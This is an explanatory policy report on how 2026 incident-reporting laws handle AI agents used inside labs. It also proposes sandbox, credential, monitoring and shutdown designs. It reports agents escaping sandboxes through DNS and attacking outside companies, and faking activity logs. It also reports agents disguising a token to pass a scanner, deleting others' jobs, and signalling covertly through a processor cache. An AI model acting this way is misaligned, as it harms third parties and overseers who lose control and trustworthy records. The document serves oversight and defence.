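The case for a report has become stronger since the hearing. METR's investigation found later in August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is much clearer evidence of deception than escaping from a sandbox. The agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the act lists as routes to catastrophic risk. A court could still side with Cal OES, because an attack on one company doesn't show that a billion-dollar loss has become much more likely.

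| Incident | California | New York, had its act been in force | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | Uncertain; Cal OES says no. If yes, to Cal OES within 15 days | Uncertain. If yes, to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, to the EU's AI Office within five days; uncertain for the unreleased model |
| The four break-ins by Claude models | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain, partly because some of the models were unreleased |
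| OpenAI's long-running model disguising a token to pass a scanner | Uncertain, but probably not | Uncertain, but probably not | Probably not |
| Jobs deleted on Anthropic's cluster | No | No | Probably not |
| Attacks on outsiders in the UK tests | Probably not | Probably not | Uncertain |

*These are readings of the rules, not decisions by courts or regulators.*

The EU rules in the table are the most favourable to reporting. According to Kwon and Casper, the Code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model, with the first report due within five days. But a model that has never been sold or used in the EU may fall outside the Act, in which case the Code's timetable would not apply.

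The state laws require a model to deceive its developer, so they fit Claude's break-ins poorly. Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package on a public site, but no published evidence shows that it was trying to fool Anthropic. In the UK tests, an agent deceived a volunteer who maintained an open-source project, not the agent's developer. The OpenAI model that split up a token comes closer to the definition because it disguised something to defeat one of its developer's controls, but it would be hard to argue that the trick showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

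The deadlines also start only when a lab discovers the incident. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, so even if New York's 72-hour rule had covered it, no report would have been due for about seven months. The discovery date is less clear in OpenAI's case. A regulator could argue that the company discovered the problem in late May, when one of its teams saw the agents' unauthorised messages, but OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet understood what it was seeing.

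Even if a company files a report, the report might not contain much. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the agents had been told, and how long the company took to notice and stop them. Without those details, officials could not tell whether the escape took great skill or the sandbox was poorly secured.

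### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses, all of which come from applying product law to systems that may never become products.

The scope of the rules is unclear because SB 53 defines neither "extensively" nor "internal use". Its definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a lab could argue that training and testing are development, not use. Most of the 2026 incidents happened in evaluations or training, so on that reading a lab's summaries could describe how its staff use coding agents but leave out the tests in which other agents attacked third parties. Cal OES could reply that a lab running a model on its own computers is plainly using it internally, and the act supports that reading too.

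Assessments also come at fixed times, while an internal system can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a lab that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. No single change seems important enough to disclose, but by March the system may be quite different from the one assessed. An assessment can also omit a warning that staff failed to escalate, as they did with the May warning before the July attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had sent officials a summary at the end of June, it would have alerted them only if someone had included that warning in the assessment.

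The EU Code partly solves this by requiring companies to update their assessments when a model changes materially, for example when it gains additional tools. But the company still judges whether a change is material, and the requirement works less well when a model gains access that the company didn't grant. When OpenAI's agents gained an internet connection by breaking out of their sandbox, the company could not reassess the risk until it found out.

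Finally, regulators lack the information they need to ask good questions. They can demand records from a company only if they know the law covers its systems, and they often need those records to find out. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code and model weights, but they would first need to know which developers to ask. New York's register will identify the companies but not the systems they run. The summaries in both states leave out the underlying test data, so officials can't check a lab's conclusions.

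Kwon and Casper wrote that internal use produces no signals that outsiders can observe. That is too strong for an agent that gets out, since Hugging Face detected its intruder, but it remains true of an agent that damages only the lab. At the August hearing, nearly a year after SB 53 passed, even the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

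### Outside checks on internal use

An outside audit could test what a lab reports about itself, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would also have covered the breach of Hugging Face, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill.

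Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits to much the same disclosure rules. Arnold and Llerena counted it among existing state laws in July 2026. An audit could find that a lab's monitoring misses its most sensitive clusters, as Anthropic's monitoring did, but only if the auditors can examine the systems as well as the paperwork. Arnold and Llerena also worry that an Illinois state agency could hold information about internal use without sharing it.

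Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more intensive checks, but no law requires them to keep those promises. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine unreleased models and how staff use them, though Anthropic allowed this investigation voluntarily.

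The quality of a voluntary check depends on who sets its limits. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI restricted them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, so they could explain what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

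SB 53 can make such promises binding. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and it must comply with that framework. If Anthropic included embedded evaluators in its framework and then broke the promise, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It could still change the framework, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

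The White House accord is voluntary and unenforceable, so it has no comparable penalty. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the executives as endorsing a federal approach that favours self-regulation. An auditor appointed under the accord could look at internal agents, but a company that limited the audit to its public products would face no legal consequence.

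In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before a planned release, according to The Straits Times. Developers have some reason to comply, because the administration had earlier blocked launches by OpenAI and Anthropic on national security grounds before allowing them. But a lab's staff may have been using a model for months before the 30 days begin, and the period never begins if the lab doesn't plan to release the model, as with Model 2.

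### The case against wider duties

The simplest objection to wider duties is that they would slow research. Labs change experimental models constantly, and researchers who had to file a report before every change would do less work, including on safety. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government worried that overregulation will discourage AI development. Cal OES made the narrower point to Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

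This is a good argument against requiring approval for each experiment, but a weak one against requiring labs to report break-ins. A short report on each of the more than 80 losses of control that California counts at OpenAI would be little work for a company of its size. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details after the emergency is over, and collecting less urgent events into periodic reports. In August, a month after the breach, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). Its support doesn't prove that stronger rules would be easy for every company to follow, since a large company may handle them more easily than its smaller rivals. But SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue.

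A more serious concern is keeping the reports secret. A useful report might explain how an agent escaped, which tools it had and what the monitoring missed, all of which a thief or a rival lab would want to know. A state agency holding such reports from every major lab would be an attractive target. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle valuable secrets, but admit that this takes secure facilities and expert staff. A state agency without them should probably collect less information, or send inspectors to read the records at the lab.

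Critics can also say that nobody knows how to separate research from other internal use, since an agent that writes code for the next model is doing both. A law that covers all research would burden harmless experiments, but an exemption for research would be easy to exploit because a lab can call almost anything research. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. That test follows the danger fairly closely, but officials would have to trust the lab's description. A limit based on the amount of computation would be easier to verify, although it would also catch some large, harmless jobs and miss a small number of agents with dangerous access.

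For incidents, the line may not have to be so exact. Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event reveals something new about the risk, such as an unexpected capability or a security failure. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computer, officials could require a report without first deciding whether the lab was using, testing or training the model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment on how California should apply SB 53, said the state would need to ensure that companies give the government enough information about serious incidents.

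## How should access and monitoring be designed for both settings?

A lab or a customer can limit and watch its agents without waiting for a law. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described many of the controls they use, but neither has published one procedure that covers both a customer's agent and a lab's own. The incidents of 2026 suggest an order that works for both:

1. List what the task must reach.
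2. Block all other network traffic.
3. Give each agent its own short-lived credentials.
4. Decide which safeguards stay on.
5. Test the sandbox.
6. Set the monitoring according to the damage the agent could do.
7. Widen access in stages.
8. Name the people who can stop the agent and those who must hear about any harm.

The order of the steps, the starting list and most of the advice on whom to tell are inferences. The other steps have at least some basis in what the labs already do. The early steps come first because they leave less for the later ones to handle. For example, if an agent can't open a database, nobody has to monitor what it does there.

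Suppose the maintainers of a software library that handles dates release a version that corrects a security flaw. The ticket company asks an agent to update the library in its repository, the store that holds a project's code and history. A lab asks another agent to update the same library in its training code, which uses the library to sort documents by date. Both agents have to change a version number, run the tests, fix whatever breaks and propose the changes.

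### List what the task needs and block the rest

Each agent needs one project's files, the new version of the library, a place to run tests and a way to propose a change. The ticket company's agent can test with invented bookings, so it doesn't need the live database. The lab's agent needs a small sample of documents and a little computing time, but not model weights or control over other people's jobs. Somebody has to list these needs before the agent starts, because an agent with a command line can reach whatever its account can reach.

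In a 2025 report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Stix and colleagues proposed a similar list for people. Their "internal usage policies" would give a few cleared staff and AI systems full access to a lab's most capable models, and give others, such as sales teams, limited access or none. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. A lab needs both kinds of list, because a cleared researcher can still connect an agent to far more than its task requires.

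For the library update, the agent may connect only to the code server and a mirror, which is the company's own copy of approved libraries. The network blocks all other connections by default, a practice both labs have published.

The connections that remain open can also be dangerous. After the July breach, OpenAI kept some connections for logging, metrics and authentication, then had agents attack them. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every service with limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

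The September 20 escape went through DNS, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, which few people would think to put on a list. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agent had to work out from clues who wrote a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It then discovered that the sandbox's DNS service forwarded queries to the outside world, and it used those queries to question a public chatbot. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and restricted DNS queries to approved domains and record types.

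A month before the escape, OpenAI had written that it designed its network controls so that compromising a single service would not open a path to the internet. In the escape, one misconfigured service was enough to open that path. The principle is still good, but a lab can't assume its network meets it just because the design calls for it.

### Give the agent its own credentials

The agent should have its own token, which gives it access to one repository, lets it propose changes but not accept them, and expires when the task ends. Stix and colleagues recommended expiring tokens and segmented networks for internal systems. Both labs have reduced standing access.

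The agent's token is safer outside the sandbox, where a separate program can attach it to approved requests. Anthropic points out that an attacker, a careless user or the model can't take a credential from a sandbox that never contains it. The agent can still misuse the token during the session, for example by proposing harmful code, so the token's permissions must also be narrow.

Subagents need the same treatment. A reasonable rule is that a subagent never gets wider permissions than the agent that started it, though neither lab has published the rule in this form. At the lab, an agent's token should also let it cancel only the jobs it launched. That limit would have stopped the subagent on Anthropic's cluster from deleting other people's work, even with its permission checks off.

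Tight limits also reduce the number of approvals. Anthropic offers a container setup in which Claude Code can run without asking about each action. For the library update, a person can then review one finished change (a new version number and a few repaired lines), which is a much better use of limited attention than clicking through a hundred prompts.

### Fewer safeguards, a narrower network and closer monitoring

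Neither library update involves attacking anything, so both agents should keep all their safeguards. For the most dangerous models, those that reach the "Critical" level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

A ban on reduced safeguards would end useful work, because some research needs a model without its usual safeguards. Evaluators can't measure how well a model writes exploits if it refuses to write them, and defenders run into the same refusals. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes how OpenAI therefore made GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, when it expanded its vetted programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

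A lab that reduces an agent's safeguards should narrow the agent's network access and monitor it more closely, because these controls can stop the same harm at different points. Suppose the safeguards, the sandbox and the monitor each miss 10% of harmful attempts, and their misses are independent. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. If the lab switches off the safeguards, one in 100 gets through. The sandbox and the monitor would each have to cut their miss rate to about 3% to bring that back to one in 1,000.

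In practice the lab would probably need to do better. Safeguards include training that makes a model less likely to attempt harm, so removing them can raise the number of attempts. The misses also aren't fully independent, because a model skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be skilled at hiding what it's doing.

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July fit this reasoning. The lab had deliberately turned off the security safeguards. Network restrictions and live monitoring should have made up for this, but the network was open by mistake and no monitor was in place to step in while the models worked.

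The labs' current practice comes close to the rule, although neither lab states it in general terms. OpenAI applies its strictest security requirements to work with Astra and to everything related to cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain how a model will behave. Anthropic applies its August requirements for outside testers to those who work with reduced security safeguards, and exempts customers who use a safeguarded model such as Fable 5.

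A security team with vetted access may need both fewer refusals and a wide network, because it has to test its company's real systems. The rule allows this if "narrower" means limited to the systems the team has permission to test, so that its agent can attack the company's own servers but can't connect to anyone else's. Anthropic said in August that it was preparing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5, which also runs without security safeguards.

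The people using such a model are also a risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee could use an unguarded model to steal its weights or launch a large cyberattack. Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing the two-person controls used for nuclear weapons. It would make sense to require a second person's approval before anyone starts a session with reduced safeguards, and to have someone other than the researcher review the session record.

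Even with all its safeguards on, an agent shouldn't get open network access, because a model may obey a harmful instruction that looks routine, as the February credential test at Anthropic showed.

### Tests that need the live internet

Some tests can't work in a sealed sandbox. An evaluator may want to know whether an agent can book a real flight, or how it behaves when a website changes halfway through a task.

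OpenAI has replaced the live internet with stored copies where it can. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of indexed and cached pages, which agents explore with ordinary browsers and other tools. OpenAI says training and most evaluations don't need the live internet.

Stored pages won't work for every evaluation, because they can't accept a payment or react to an unusual request. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems after deciding that the real internet must be simulated, and a model that has practised for months on a realistic simulation might make that mistake more readily. No published experiment tests this, so it's only a reason to check for the effect.

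Anthropic makes an exception to its default for tests that need a connection. It works with the outside evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run in which the model acts outside its declared scope. Reliability is a demanding condition because an agent can submit a form in less than a second, and a monitor that reads the record a minute later is too late to stop it.

A checkpoint outside the sandbox would come closer to meeting it. The checkpoint would hold each request until a monitor had compared it with the scope of the test. It could let the agent read an agreed set of sites, but require a person's approval before the agent uploaded anything, created an account or sent a message. Where possible, the evaluator should own the sites the agent acts on. These checks would slow the test considerably, and the delays would make some sites behave differently.

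The hardest case is a test that removes the safeguards and also gives agents open internet access, as in the UK exercise where agents acted against real targets in about one run in 12. A serious argument for such tests is that criminals may eventually use a similar model online without safeguards, and it would be better for a government institute to learn first what the model does.

An evaluator can get much of that information by measuring the unguarded model's skill offline and observing the safeguarded model's conduct online. This would miss behaviour that appears only when an unguarded model is online. But until someone can show that a monitor stops these runs in time, accepting that gap seems fair, because the people at risk have not agreed to take part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was as if a new aeroplane had crashed on a test flight and landed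 on people who weren't even passengers.

### What Anthropic asks outside testers to check

Irregular's open connection was a simple mistake that a check before the run could have caught. Anthropic's August 2026 practices for outside testers start from a sealed sandbox and add several such checks.

In the supervised escape attempt, the model first studies the sandbox's configuration without running anything, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, the whole attempt takes place inside a second sandbox, so that escaping the first leads only into the second.

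Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may consist of hundreds or thousands of runs. A short trial can give the tester false confidence. If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of the agent finding a way out, 50 trial runs would reveal the flaw only about 5% of the time, but an evaluation of 2,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one escape.

Components that a company builds itself deserve the most suspicion. Anthropic found that the widely used isolation programs in its products held up well, while its own traffic checker let Cowork's files out. But OpenAI's attacking agents found holes in several kinds of virtual machine, so even established software needs testing against new models. They also found a way for isolated agents to communicate by changing the contents of a processor's cache (a small, fast memory) and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI has fixed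 the flaws it found, but according to Diario TI, outside evaluators say they have not verified all of the fixes.

The tester must also confirm that the task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to succeed, and that can take them out of scope. The same check helps with everyday work. Before starting the agent, the company should confirm that the corrected date library is in the mirror, because the agent may look elsewhere if it's missing. The company should also give the agent an easy way to report that it can't finish, since an agent that couldn't quit caused one of Anthropic's break-ins.

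Anthropic also asks testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if the network is open by mistake. An agent that is told it has no access, and then finds that it does, has a reason to think the internet it can see is fake. Instructions can lose their effect during a long run, so Anthropic asks for real-time monitoring as well. If the model goes beyond the scope, the monitor alerts a person and the exercise ends.

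The main weakness of these practices is that they depend on each tester keeping its commitment. Anthropic's post doesn't describe any audit to confirm that testers ran the checks, and a busy firm may be tempted to skip a slow check that has passed repeatedly.

### Set monitoring by the damage the agent could do

The lab's library update needs closer monitoring than the ticket company's because the lab's agent works near shared machines and training data. How closely an agent is monitored should depend on how much damage it could do, whichever organisation runs it. If a customer connects an agent to its live bookings, that agent needs a level of monitoring closer to the lab's.

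OpenAI already sorts some of its monitoring by risk. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal coding agents go straight to review by an AI model, without the cheapest screening first. The idea of extending this to every agent, based on what each can access, is an inference.

Sorting by risk also partly answers the objection about cost. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that a 20% monitoring overhead will reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build advanced models. If only a tenth of a lab's agent work can reach valuable systems, monitoring that tenth at the same 20% overhead would add 2% to the cost of running all its agents. The lab would still need to sample the rest, because an agent that escapes its sandbox may reach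 systems not on its list.

Isolation can make monitoring harder. Companies that tried Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to that software as a single opaque program. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

It's better to keep the virtual machine, because removing it to make the agent's activity visible would also restore the agent's access to the rest of the computer. The company can instead record what crosses the boundary by routing every file transfer, network request and use of an outside tool through a program that the agent doesn't control. That program can send a live copy to the company's security team. This misses what happens entirely inside the virtual machine, but damage there is easier to contain.

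The records also need protection from the agents, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs during the July incident. In September, OpenAI recommended keeping transcripts in storage where records can't be changed once written, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Privacy limits what a lab should record about customers. A log of everything the ticket company's agent read would be a second copy of the company's code and data that someone could steal. The company can keep the full log itself, while the lab checks requests as they arrive and holds records only for as long as the contract permits. The company should probably keep its log for longer than 30 days, given how long some break-ins went unnoticed. It can leave out passengers' details if the agent tests with invented bookings. In the lab's own update, privacy is a weaker reason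 to limit logging unless the training documents contain personal data.

### Widen access in stages

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, it relies heavily on the sandbox. Once staff use the model, they can give it wider internet access and connect it to Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training, system-level controls and real-time monitoring.

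OpenAI argues that limited internal use is a safety measure, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Its main evidence is that staff using its long-running model found failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures.

This is a good reason to let a few people use a new model under close monitoring before many people do, but it does little to justify giving the model wide access at the start. OpenAI could learn from the failures because little was at stake, and the model would have behaved the same way if its mistakes could have destroyed something valuable.

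A clean record is also limited evidence of reliability. If an agent completes 300 tasks without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 30,000 clean tasks would show that the rate is below one in 10,000, but only if the monitor would have noticed a failure and later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

The library agent could start in a copy of the repository, then propose changes to the real one, and later accept minor updates on its own when all tests pass. The ticket company might reach that last stage after a few hundred updates, because it can undo a bad change in minutes. The lab should still require a person to approve code that feeds a major training run, because a fault there could spoil months of work before anyone noticed.

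A staged plan means little unless the lab says what would justify the next stage. OpenAI says it will keep the live internet out of training until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that the company hasn't explained what those safeguards would look like. Without a criterion set in advance, pressure to finish a project may determine when the lab widens access.

### Apollo Research's proposals for internal use

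Stix and colleagues propose that a company test a model before its own staff use it, and that certain results, defined in advance, oblige the company to act. The tests would look especially for *scheming*, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developers. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on other tests, which would make their results worthless.

An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would run the tests, set up the access limits and report the results. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether staff may use the model and, if so, who may use it and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, because employees have an interest in approving the model. For models that affect national security, the board could consist of government officials.

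The board could also review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss and call in outside assessors. But the company may be able to overrule or dissolve it, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. If the board can only advise, an executive in a hurry to put a model into use can easily ignore it.

They also suggest limiting the share of critical code that an internal model may write by itself. That would be a much larger change now than in 2025, when they proposed it. According to Transformer, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026. A lab could still apply the limit to a narrow category, such as the code that controls monitoring, because an agent's mistake there might hide all its later mistakes.

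Under one proposal, before internal use of a model begins, the lab would give a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests to the staff who will use it and to selected government agencies. The public would get only an outline, partly to avoid encouraging a race between labs. Officials would have learned about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 this way without the lab having to release it.

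### Safety cases and who can veto a run

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI labs did. For the lab's library update, one claim might be that the agent can't alter the main training data. The evidence would be that its token doesn't permit writing there and that an attempt to write there failed in testing.

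Writing down a safety case shows which facts it depends on. If it depends on a cluster having no path to the internet, discovering a DNS gap invalidates it, and every run that relies on the same assumption should stop. Stix and colleagues suggest defining an incident as anything that invalidates a safety case or weakens one of its claims, which would include such a gap.

OpenAI proposed on September 29, 2026, that labs write a safety case before each advanced reinforcement learning run. The case would cover how the lab trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Several senior managers would review the case, and any one could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

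OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, so they didn't apply to an employee's everyday coding agent. By November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which agents generate output, including evaluations and data processing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted the proposal would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be far better than what labs did at the time.

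The people who write a safety case usually want the run to go ahead, so they may overlook the evidence against it. A veto helps only if a reviewer is willing to use it, and all the reviewers in OpenAI's proposal are the company's own managers. An outside reviewer, such as the board that Stix and colleagues describe, would have less to lose by saying no.

OpenAI acknowledges that these reviews slow its releases, and that its work on research security caused great cost and delay. For something like a library update, the delay should be small because a lab can approve one standard setup and reuse it. Delay matters more for a major training run, because a rival that skips the review may get ahead.

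InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a December proposal for common safety standards, said its autumn pause had hurt it competitively and that it had accepted this without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants each lab to prove that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass an agreed level of capability, but leaves open who would enforce this. Although competition is a strong argument for common rules, it hardly excuses a lab for skipping a check on a sandbox, since much of the resulting harm may fall on people outside the industry.

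### Who can stop the agent

On September 20, OpenAI's monitor flagged a run, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack within three minutes, according to The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026). The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

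OpenAI later recommended that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule alone would not have helped in September, because somebody did acknowledge the alert. A better default is for the run to pause unless a named person examines the evidence and clears the run to continue. That person should be able to stop any run without asking the researcher who owns it, and the researcher should not be able to restart it alone.

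OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November, enforces such a decision technically. Every research job gets an identifying number, and the system that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in the system that runs the model, rather than in the code of individual jobs, because researchers constantly change that code.

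The 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, so Control Room would not have shortened the hours of confusion in September. It also stops only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the surrounding program may keep running, and that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor the number of false alarms that have stopped jobs. Stopping the model does not stop a script the agent has already started, such as one that deletes files. A stop order should therefore also cancel the agent's token and end every process the agent started.

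Both the customer and the lab need a way to stop a public agent. The customer can end the session and cancel the token, and the lab can cut off the model if the same fault appears among many customers. Neither control can fully replace the other, because the customer knows its own systems and the lab can see patterns across accounts.

### Who must hear about harm

The law only partly covers reports to officials, so a lab should decide in advance whom else it will tell. It should first tell the owners of any system the agent entered, even if the agent seems to have done no damage, because they may need to change passwords at once. Anthropic notified three affected organisations four days after it began searching its records. A lab could send a short notice sooner and provide the details later.

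People inside the lab also need to know where a misaligned model's output has gone. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking this, for example into training data or the grading of other models, so that the lab can remove its effects. Stix and colleagues also propose that labs and governments write emergency plans together, to settle in advance who has the power to act.

A warning about a malicious prompt can expose agents to it if the warning includes the prompt's text. After the February credential test, Anthropic's staff discussed the malicious prompt on Slack until someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the instructions. It would be safer to describe the attack in the warning and keep the working text where agents can't read it.

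### The library update in both settings

The table applies these choices to the two updates. It is an example, not a configuration that either company has published.

| | Ticket company's repository | Lab's training code |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Library mirror and code server | Internal mirror and code server; no route to the internet |
| Credentials | Token for one repository, ending with the task | The same, plus a small computing allowance and control only of its own jobs |
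| Approval | One programmer reviews the finished change | Two people review it, including one from the team that runs the training |
| Monitoring | Safeguards check requests; the company keeps the log | Real-time monitor reads the whole trajectory; permanent record |
| Stopping power | The company's engineer on duty; the lab can also cut off the model | Safety staff on duty, without the researcher's consent |
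| Responsibility | The company for access and approval; the lab for the model and faults in its product | A named manager at the lab, for the update and any harm to outsiders |

A mirror that waits a day before copying new releases can keep out a library version containing an attacker's malicious code, if that version is removed within the day. Claude Mythos 5's package stayed on PyPI for only about an hour, so such a mirror would not have copied it. The delay would also hold back real security fixes by a day, but a person could check an urgent fix and let it through early.

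If the bad version reaches the mirror, its code runs when the agent starts the tests. In both settings, the code has no credentials to steal and no open route to the attacker. It can damage the agent's copy of the project, which the company or lab can throw away. The library's instructions might also contain a planted command that the agent saves in its notes for later sessions. Anthropic warns that agents reload such notes every time they start, so whoever cleans up has to delete the notes along with the copy.

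The greater danger comes after approval, when the library runs outside the agent's sandbox, on the ticket company's live server or in the lab's training system. The live server therefore needs its own network limits, and reviewers need to check the library as well as the few lines the agent repaired. The ticket company can return to the old version as soon as it discovers the problem, although it may already have lost passengers' data. The lab has to find every experiment that used the bad version and work out whether any model learned from corrupted documents, which it can do only if it recorded which version each run used.
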